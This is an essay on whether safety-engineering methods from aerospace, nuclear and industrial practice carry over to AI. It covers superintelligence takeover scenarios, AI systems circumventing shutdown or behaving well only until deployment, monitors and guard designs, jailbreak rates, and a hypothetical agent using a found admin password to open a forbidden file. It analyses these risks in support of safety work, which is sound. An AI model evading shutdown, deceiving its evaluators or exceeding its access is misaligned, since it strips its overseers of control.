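Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about assessing the risks of AI before deployment. In their first essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that such analysis suits AI badly because its risks are so hard to establish in advance, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Khlaaf and Myers West want a threshold, and evidence that a system meets it, before anyone uses the system. Part of this conflict is only apparent, since Narayanan and Kapoor exclude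 military AI and Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about it. A company can reverse a few bad payments and learn from them, but an army cannot reverse a strike on the wrong house, so it needs any evidence about its targeting software before using it.

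## The view that advanced AI is a larger problem of a different kind

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects advanced AI to bring irreversible mistakes on a far larger scale than one misdirected strike. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, published in February 2026, he concludes that the methods that make space probes and missile guidance work do not apply to such an AI in their current form, but that people would need something at least as strict to have a chance of getting it right.

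### How a device comes to work the first time

From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did early feasibility studies and doesn't call himself an expert on high-reliability engineering. But his account adds to the eight steps used for aircraft, because he explains what engineers have to understand before their tests mean much.

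Engineers start by knowing exactly what a device should do and in what conditions. A sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, as long as temperature and vibration stay within a stated range. The engineers then build mathematical models that predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of each part. These models include the chance that parts fail, which usually shows where the design needs spare parts, wider margins or regular inspections. The models have to predict firmly that the device will work.

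Tests then check the models as much as the device. Suppose the models predict that a bracket will resonate at 140 vibrations a second, but in testing it resonates at 120. Nothing has broken, so the bracket would get through a pass-or-fail test. Engineers who work this way would still want to know why the prediction was wrong, because whatever they misunderstood about the bracket may matter more in flight.

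The Parker team could test for heat, radiation and vibration, but it had no way to test the sensor in the corona. The sensor worked there the first time. The engineers understood the sensor well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions that no test had reproduced.

### An AI that founds a company

Byrnes asks how this approach would work for an AI as intelligent as the most capable people. Jeff Bezos used his brain to make $250 billion, so the owner of such an AI would want it to do the same, by founding a company and running it without supervision. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees hadn't invented it yet. An AI founder would likewise spend its days on tasks that nobody can describe now. It would judge its success by intuitions it had picked up on the job, and it would make too many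 decisions, too quickly, for people to track.

Such an AI fails the first condition on the engineers' list. Unlike a sensor, which people buy to do what its specification requires, an AI founder would be valuable for doing what its owner could not have specified. Byrnes therefore thinks the specification Achiam wants would not help, and the safety researchers who have begun to write such documents are wasting their time. He also doubts that a list of prohibitions would be enough.

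This argument is about one very demanding use of AI. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that an AI superhuman at mathematical proofs could speed up research while having little direct effect on anything else. Replying to another commenter, Byrnes puts the economic incentive to build the more ambitious kind at a quadrillion dollars. His case thus depends on a forecast that somebody will build AI that runs companies unaided for years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to hand over important work slowly, would probably dispute the forecast more than the engineering.

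### Why equal rigour is still the minimum

Byrnes expects that AIs of this kind will eventually be faster, more numerous and more competent than people, and able to take over the world if they want to. Developers can run some tests safely beforehand, but the first time these AIs spread around the world and can entrench their own power, their decisions have to be acceptable, because people may not get another try. The Parker team was in the same position with its sensor. Byrnes thinks that getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation would be "very difficult" with the practices on his list and "hopeless" without them.

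The two conclusions are compatible, since people can need something that nobody knows how to provide. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what the equivalent for AI would look like, but he supposes the specification and tests would cover the AI's motivation or disposition rather than its individual actions. He also thinks AI companies lack the capability, culture and time to do this work, and generally lack even the desire. He sees some truth in Achiam's complaint about neglected engineering practice, but directs it at OpenAI, where Achiam works, and its competitors.

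An aviation authority would not let an aircraft fly if its builders could not explain why it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the same principle applied to AI. Their main demand, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task.

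### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares call the alignment of a superintelligence "a cursed problem". Their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, defines it as getting useful work from a superintelligence, reliably and without causing a catastrophe. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains how they compare this problem with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than the operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security must withstand every odd case that an intelligent attacker might exploit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to combine these difficulties, and the attacker might be the system itself.

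*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the comparison with space probes. Nobody could visit the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so NASA's engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. The engineers could repair many faults by sending updates, but they could not repair a fault in the update system itself that way.

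The loss of the Mars Observer illustrates how tests on the ground may miss a fault. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew all the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth would have reproduced those eleven months exactly. Yudkowsky thinks that the change from today's AI to superintelligence will be much larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and that developers understand AI far less well than NASA understood the probe.

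These comparisons support the view that some engineering problems are very hard. They are weaker evidence that AI is a new kind of problem, because engineers have learned to build reactors, probes and secure computers, if imperfectly. Kraus adds that historical analogies can mislead about a technology with no clear precedent. Nuclear weapons, for example, developed from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of any superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some comparisons make alignment look easier. Their case is better judged on the four ways in which AI is supposed to differ, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

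### The harm could be final

Yudkowsky and Byrnes fear that advanced AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody to learn from the failure. A reactor accident can kill thousands of people, but the survivors can investigate it and change the design. The loss of the Mars Observer ended one mission, and NASA could build another probe.

Risk is usually expressed as each person's chance of dying, which conceals this difference. Starr's upper limit for nuclear power allowed each person a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000. If a technology exposed all 8.3 billion people to that risk independently, it would kill about 830,000 a year. That loss would be terrible but steady, and governments could try to reduce it. A technology with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody at once would expose each person to the same risk, but it would have about a 1% chance of ending humanity within a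 century. A limit on individual risk alone is the same for both technologies, so applying it to one that might kill everybody would leave out what Yudkowsky and Byrnes care about most.

Kraus separately questions whether an AI could do this much harm, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would remove some of the routes that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and inexpensive AI monitors could read a more capable system's messages for signs of malice. Billions of other capable AI agents might also oppose an AI that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these agents might work together and exclude people. Kraus doesn't think anyone can settle these questions yet, but he accepts that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

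### The system pursues goals and can work around restrictions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to do something like look for a way past its shutdown system, which a stuck valve never does. As Kraus explains, they do not mean that the AI would have feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps, so people can usefully describe it as wanting to win. Training rewards such behaviour because it leads to success. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet those people now crave ice cream, and training may similarly produce goals that developers did not have in mind.

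A system that pursues a goal can make tests of its safety misleading by behaving well until it is deployed. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they are fit to handle a billion. A clever thief would return the ten dollars and wait. Bench tests of a pressure gauge also have limits, but a gauge has no goal that would lead it to perform differently during a test.

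Kraus finds the comparison with evolution weak. Evolution had no engineers who could pause it, examine the results and devise new tests, and no companies that had to sell useful products and obey the law. These differences are a good reason to doubt that AI must acquire aims hostile to people, but an AI could work around a restriction without any hostile aim. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program and denies it access to one file. If the agent finds an old administrator's password and opens the file, it may only be trying to finish the job. Engineers have methods for this because computer security has long dealt with intelligent opponents, but they have much less experience with a product that may itself be the opponent.

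### Nobody designed the inner workings

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and other engineers can read it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as "grown, not crafted". Kraus explains that developers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure then adjusts them over months while it processes trillions of words. The final numbers determine what the model does, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and work out how it will behave. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside models, have made progress, but the models remain largely opaque.

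This matters because Byrnes's engineers relied on an explanation of how each part contributes to the whole. Without one, a developer can record that a model passed a test but can't say much about why it passed or under what other conditions it would.

Yudkowsky illustrates the gap by imagining an engineer asked to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal, using the same careful process that produces space probes. The engineer would refuse. A probe project starts from a design that, according to well-established science, should work if nothing surprising happens, and the careful process is for dealing with surprises. Nobody has such a design for the virus. The process could still be useful, because an engineer who followed it would conclude that the virus should not be released.

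But people often build useful things without a full theory. Yudkowsky mentions that metallurgists before the twentieth century mixed and heated metals by recipe, though they could not predict the crystal structures of their alloys. He accepts the comparison for AI researchers who work on current models and make no promises about superintelligence. Builders who lack a theory can add generous safety margins, watch what fails and improve the next version. This works as long as they can survive the failures and future conditions resemble past ones. The lack of a theory is therefore a much greater problem for Byrnes's AI founder than for a program that sorts X-rays for a doctor to read.

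### The technology changes faster than assurance can follow

Each change to a system calls for a new review of its safety case. If developers make changes faster than assessors can review them, the evidence always describes an earlier version. This concern has grown as AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, however, because more code does not necessarily mean better models.

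METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers better evidence. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examine Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but was allowed to use Anthropic's models free of charge.

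METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

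Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions and have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic understandably wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up.

Doubling the rate of progress may require a much larger increase in the speed of research, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the developers' methods use that power. If computing power grows at its old rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, improvement in methods grows with the square root of the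 amount of work, so researchers have to do four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If she is right, METR's eleven weeks at the company were equivalent to more than two years of research at the old speed.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how this affects assurance. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this finding on 5 November,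 16 weeks after 15 July. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic would have improved its models in that time as much as it previously did in 32 weeks.

People who test only released products may notice the change even later. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear once the company's unreleased models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

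Assessors can use AI too, as METR did for its data analysis, so assurance may also speed up. Unlike the other three differences, this one depends partly on a choice. An aircraft maker could also change its designs faster than anyone could check them, but the regulator does not let a new version carry passengers until it has been checked. AI companies could also wait, or a government could require them to. The acceleration is a strong reason for such a rule, because the risk of releasing an unchecked version rises with the amount that has changed.

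### Reliable on a dry track

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of an AI that runs a company for years, and proposes the smaller goal of making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks. For example, a single run of a language model would resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Engineers have made cars much safer without first predicting everything cars would do to society. Reliable components would not solve every problem of a large AI system, but the commenter thinks they could be a big part of the solution.

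Byrnes answers that this is like engineering a car to drive at under ten kilometres an hour on a warm, dry indoor track. It is better than nothing, but the car may be useless at high speed in cold rain. Even a single car would fail, so his objection is not about the effects of a billion cars on the world. The problem is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it.

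He therefore distinguishes reliability from robustness, which the commenter had treated as one quality. A system is reliable if it consistently does a specific thing in a specific kind of situation, and robust if it keeps behaving well when the situation changes. The car might be 99.99% reliable on the track and 10% reliable in the rain. Byrnes is willing to believe that language models can become very reliable, but he thinks they are much less robust. His evidence is that, despite years of work, nobody has built one that users cannot *jailbreak*, or trick into ignoring its restrictions.

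In the commenter's example, if a model resists 99.99% of attacks and somebody makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A real attacker does better by studying which attempts come closest and varying them, so the attacks soon stop resembling the ones in the test. The 99.99% rate on the test attacks may then be a poor guide to how well the model resists the new ones.

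The smaller goal is still worth pursuing where somebody can keep the conditions of use close to the test conditions. A hospital can restrict a model to one kind of scan from one make of scanner, and retest it when the scanner changes. Byrnes agrees that developers need robustness but disagrees with the commenter about how to get it. He doesn't expect more trials on the dry track to provide it, because predicting how a car will behave in the rain requires understanding how the car works.

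## The view that the established methods carry over only in part

Many safety engineers who have studied AI accept Byrnes's point that predicting how a system will behave in new conditions requires understanding how it works. But they draw a more practical conclusion than he does, which is that when nobody understands a component well enough to trust it, engineers can sometimes design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on that component. Engineers did this long before machine learning, with purchased software whose history nobody could trace.

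On this view, people who want AI to meet existing standards tend to underestimate how much of the usual evidence nobody can produce for a trained model, while people who think the standards no longer suit AI often discard hazard analysis and independent protection along with the methods that do fail. Safety engineers and AI researchers also rarely meet. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that both groups held regular events on "AI safety", but that attendance was too lopsided for them to reach a shared understanding. The two groups often have different names for the same problem. For example, an engineer who asks how a delivery robot might obey an instruction in the narrowest and least helpful way is looking for what AI researchers call *specification gaming*.

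### Which of the eight steps fail

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the difficulty to two properties of modern AI, machine learning and generality, which damage different parts of the eight-step process.

Machine learning undermines specification and verification. Training sets a neural network's parameters, so nobody can specify how the network should work internally, and reviewers have no such specification to check it against. They can only test its external behavior, which gives low confidence in the system.

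A model's generality undermines the five steps before those. Unlike the makers of an autopilot, who know which aircraft it will fly, the makers of a general-purpose model do not know whether a customer will use it to plan voyages or mark homework. Without knowing the environment, they cannot do the hazard analysis or the steps that depend on it.

| Step | Learned component with one known use | General-purpose model |
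|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Engineers can describe it | Unknown until somebody builds a product |
| 2. System requirements | Engineers can write them | Different for each product |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Feasible, with some new questions | Broad categories of harm only |
| 4. Safety requirements | Follow from the hazards | Broad limits only |
| 5. Validation | Feasible | No definite use to validate against |
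| 6. Specification | Nobody can state how the component works | The same problem |
| 7. Verification | Mostly testing from outside | The same problem |
| 8. Assurance case | Has to rely on other parts of the system | Has no particular system to argue about |

A medical example from McDermid and Jia shows how much remains possible in the middle column. They rebuilt a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The program had learned its policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A sudden large change in vasopressor dose can make blood pressure fall or rise sharply, or disturb the heart's rhythm. The learned policy would have made such a change for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% under the treatment doctors actually gave. McDermid and Jia based a safety requirement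 on this hazard and set out to train a safer policy. They could identify and measure the hazard without knowing how the network worked, because they knew what the drug does to patients.

Hazard analysis needs some new questions for AI systems. A traditional analyst asks what would happen if an output were late, wrong or missing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also suggest asking what would happen if it were a lie, or biased, or offensive, and imagining how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same job. Microsoft could have done this before it released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day, hostile users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

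The right-hand column is harder to repair, and the problem predates AI. Road-vehicle standards allow engineers to analyse a part before they know which car it will go into. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, found this difficult even for an electric motor, on which one of them had advised. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

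### What the developers' safety frameworks leave out

Around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 leading developers agreed to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks for the traditional steps, and found no account of how to turn hazards into explicit requirements or how to surround a weakly assured component with stronger ones. The frameworks relied on weak methods such as red-teaming. When testers found a problem, the remedy was to adjust the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

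They also object that the evidence of safety is too weak for the danger claimed. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a risk to human existence might call for a rate a thousand times lower. A few weeks of trying to make a model misbehave cannot support a claim close to either rate. This criticism is hard to answer, and a developer who takes extinction seriously has the most reason to accept it.

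Bloomfield and Rushby also think the frameworks concentrate too much on catastrophes and too little on harm from AI that is only fairly good. If one conversation in a million led to an injury, a product with 100 million conversations a day would injure 100 people daily, even without malicious users or superhuman ability. They put such harms first partly because they thought in 2025 that language models had no real model of the world and that human-level general AI was not yet in sight. The mathematical proofs that AI models have produced since then make that a poor reason to postpone work on catastrophes. The point about weak evidence doesn't depend on those beliefs.

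Some developers have adopted safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that these developers use the name and leave out most of the method. They typically start a safety case for a frontier model when the model is finished, and use it to argue that tests have found no unacceptable danger. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft's safety depends on many decisions about its design and construction, so test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A comparable case for an AI model would include decisions made before training, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

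Supporters of safety cases for AI often cite the method's success in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this success is weak evidence if AI safety cases leave out the techniques those industries used. They accept that the developers' tests can be rigorous, and would include them in a longer argument.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a more ambitious proposal made in 2024 by David Dalrymple and colleagues, aims to provide a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings, and a formal *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then checks that the AI's behaviour stays within the specification, given the world model. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds related work.

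Bloomfield and Rushby count this as three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. They concede that the others may be implicit, but want hazard analysis, validation and the assurance case to be explicit because these steps matter most and go wrong most often.

The chemical vessel from the first section shows why. Suppose a computer proves that the feed valve will always close in time to keep the pressure below 100 bar. Then a fire starts beside the vessel and heats the liquid, and the pressure passes 100 bar even though the feed valve is shut. The proof was correct, and a better verifier would not have helped, because nobody had listed fire as a hazard and so the world model did not include it.

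Still, the proposal has more to offer than the count of three suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that verification fails for machine learning, so a method that made it work would fill a gap. They regard the proposal as speculative, and their objection is strongest for a general-purpose model, whose world model would have to cover almost everything.

### Safety work on the model and on the product

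McDermid and colleagues divide the work into upstream and downstream safety. *Upstream* safety concerns the general-purpose model and is mostly the job of its developer, who tests what the model can do and trains it to refuse harmful requests. *Downstream* safety concerns a product in the setting where it is used. The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home, where it touches frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where the main danger may be to the staff who repair it. Engineers might limit the force of its grip in the care home and make sure staff can switch off its autonomy before approaching it in the factory.

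The distinction helps in interpreting test results. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to trick models into ignoring their restrictions have succeeded tens of percent of the time, whereas safety engineers often aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations. They point out that the importance of this gap depends on how the model is used. Tricking a recipe assistant into swearing does little harm, but the same weakness in software that approves prescriptions could kill somebody.

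Each kind of work needs results from the other. The model's developer may discover a general weakness, such as poor performance when conditions differ from those in training. The product's engineers then have to work out how it affects their product. For a driverless car trained in France, they would ask whether German road signs look different, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are large enough to recognise at the same distance. McDermid and colleagues propose that developers describe these weaknesses in a form that product engineers can use as prompts in a hazard analysis. They present this as a research idea, and it would require developers to share more about their models' failures than they may want to.

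McDermid and colleagues would divide regulation in a similar way. A maritime authority knows about ships but lacks the legal powers and staff to investigate a language model that also serves hospitals and banks. A national AI regulator could advise it and watch for failures that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system going wrong at once. People also use general-purpose models directly, so some dangers have no downstream engineer to deal with them. They therefore treat upstream safety partly as contributing to the older discipline and partly as a separate field.

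### Safe use without safe AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, write about machines and industrial plants. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, they argue that engineers often make the mistake of trying to prove that the AI itself is safe. A company that insists on this proof must choose a type of AI simple enough to analyse, and may lose the ability that made AI attractive. Companies usually want AI for a purpose other than safety, such as saving fuel, so they can often leave safety to conventional equipment.

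Their design can be applied to the vessel. Suppose the owners want a neural network to control the feed because it wastes less energy than the old control program. They keep the old program and the shutdown, which has its own gauge and valve. They also add a monitor, a short program that reads the pressure many times a second and selects either the network or the old program to control the feed for the next moment.

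The vessel normally runs below 70 bar. If the pressure reaches 80, the monitor gives control to the old program, which closes the feed valve. The valve takes up to five seconds to close and the pump adds at most one bar per second, so the pressure peaks at 85 bar or less. If the monitor or the old program fails, the shutdown acts at 90 bar and the pressure stops rising by 95, still below the limit of 100. This arithmetic requires no knowledge of how the network works, and it would still hold if the network kept learning while it ran the plant.

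Winther and Fredriksen conclude that in this arrangement, mistakes by the AI are mainly a problem of reliability, because a mistake may stop production but the shutdown still prevents the accident. This is not quite right for the vessel, because the shutdown may fail once in 120 demands. The original calculation assumed that control-loop failures would require a shutdown about once in ten years. Suppose the network lets the pressure climb to 80 bar once a month. If the pressure went on to reach the shutdown level every time, there would be 12 demands a year instead of 0.1, and the risk of a death would be about 100 times the company's target.

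The original figure is restored only if the monitor and the old program together miss no more than one climb in 120. That is as strict as the requirement on the shutdown, so the owners would have to build and check the two almost as carefully as the shutdown. If the network strays only once a year, the monitor and the old program may miss one climb in ten, a much easier target. The owners therefore need to know roughly how often the network strays, and to check again after it has learned something new, but they do not have to prove that it is safe.

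Nuclear power stations use a similar layered arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the reactor running within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest level. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

Some plants have no separate shutdown, and their control program has to keep them safe. Winther and Fredriksen think AI may still be usable there if engineers can establish three claims:

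- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old program can recover from the state in which it receives control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

None of these claims holds automatically. The old program may never have had to take over a nearly full vessel with the pump running. If it shares a computer with the network, the network might use up the processing time the program needs. The first claim also depends on how fast the process changes. If the pressure could rise by ten bar per second, a handover at 80 bar would be useless, because the pressure would reach 130 bar by the time the valve closed.

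The same approach works for some AI that doesn't control machinery. If a language model writes a timetable, an ordinary program can check that no teacher is in two rooms at once. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it doesn't matter how the AI produced a result if a trustworthy tool can check it.

### What the guard cannot protect against

A guard protects against the hazards its designers considered, under the conditions they assumed, and a learned controller may change those conditions. Suppose the owners later let the network set the pump's speed as well. The network learns to save energy by running the pump in short, fast bursts, which raise the pressure by three bar per second. The shutdown still acts at 90 bar and the valve still closes in five seconds, but the pressure now reaches 105 bar. Every part meets its specification, but the specification was written for a slower pump, and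 nobody reviewed it when the network was given control of the speed.

The guard also responds only to what it measures. A pressure gauge does not show that the network has let the level fall so low that the next unit is about to run dry. The owners can add a guard for that, but only once somebody has thought of it. Driverless taxis have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents reported by San Francisco in which the cars got in the way of emergency crews, a hazard that a guard against collisions would not prevent.

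Many hazards are also much harder to measure than pressure. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions by using radar or laser sensors and simple rules, and stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road. Bloomfield and Rushby are less optimistic because, although emergency braking helps with a stopped car ahead, they cite tests in which it did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake hard for an empty cardboard box that a better system would recognise and drive over. To handle such situations well, the guard has to interpret its sensor data. That usually takes machine learning, which then gives the guard the weakness it was supposed to protect against.

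The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows how perception can fail. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and the classification changed so often that the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same interpretation of the scene would have predicted it no better. Developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but in 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby knew of no way to give strong assurance for these methods.

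Designers can sometimes restrict the task instead. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation as a guard, whatever software flies it. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not have to recognise cyclists. Such restrictions limit what the AI can do, but they allow engineers to demonstrate that the system is safe.

Developers can seldom check a general-purpose chatbot this way, because no simple instrument measures whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful. They therefore train restrictions into the model or use another model to check it, and either safeguard may fail along with the model. Bloomfield and Rushby expect internal restrictions to do some good, but they want developers to provide interfaces for customers to attach outside checks suited to their own products. For instance, a clinic could block any dose above the limit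 in its drug database.

They consider their method infeasible for guarding AI that is more capable than people and sets its own goals, partly because the guard would need an accurate picture of a world that the AI might represent quite differently. For such systems they rely instead on aligning the AI's goals with people's, which is the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Byrnes. The vessel's network is much easier to guard because it can move only one valve and has no access to the shutdown's settings.

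### How far sector rules now admit machine learning

Standards committees have begun to write rules for learned components and have moved fastest on road vehicles. ISO published PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. McDermid and colleagues describe such work as mostly an extension of established safety engineering, with AI as one part of a larger system.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case. Its third edition added self-driving lorries, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). That edition was still the latest in mid-2026, according to ANSI's catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). McDermid and Jia complained that the original version set requirements "around" the learned parts without making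 clear what evidence would satisfy them. The standard does, however, call for extensive monitoring in service. For example, a company might claim that its cars stay at least a metre away from pedestrians and count how often they come closer. If the count rose, the company would have a warning, before anyone was hurt, that the safety case was going wrong.

Aviation has moved more slowly. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the US-based SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the same month, gives June 2026 as the committee's target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's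 work programme, in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, also includes a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such software with confidence. Its research ended in September 2024, but the committee's delays suggest that the difficulty remains.

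For industrial plants, the main change will come from the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions. The new edition sorts AI into technology classes according to how well existing safety methods apply to it. BSI, the British standards body, has a draft of the first part on its website. In that draft, the standard applies to class I, which existing methods can handle. It applies to class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A large neural network is unlikely to fit in class I.

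Neither document was ready by the middle of 2026. The final text of the software part of IEC 61508 entered formal approval on 1 June, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry in the Albanian standards catalogue. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* gives 13 November as the date when voting on Part 7 was due to close. The volume of examples for the companion document was still a committee draft in April, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

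These rules matter most to a company that wants to use machine learning in the shutdown system itself. The vessel's owners want it only in the ordinary control loop, and the safety calculation already accounts for occasional failures there. They can proceed under the existing approach if the shutdown system stays separate and they have good evidence of how often the network will make a shutdown necessary.

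## Can anyone specify what the system must do?

Every method described so far depends on somebody writing down the right requirements. Byrnes thinks nobody can do that for an advanced AI, while Achiam thinks AI companies could and should try. Traditional safety engineering is an awkward benchmark here because specification was already its weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to faulty requirements, and none to faulty verification. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

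### One sensor and an automatic command

The MAX was an updated 737 with larger engines. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS also kept the MAX's handling so close to the previous model's that pilots needed no simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash.

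That specification is short, and the software carried it out. The problem was that Boeing assumed the sensor reading would normally match the real angle of attack, and that pilots would quickly correct MCAS if it didn't. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

Boeing's hazard analysis did include MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing rated this hazard "major", the second lowest of four grades, because it expected pilots to cope. It assumed they would respond within three seconds, pull back on the control column, and then use the thumb switches on the control wheel to return the stabiliser to its proper position. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

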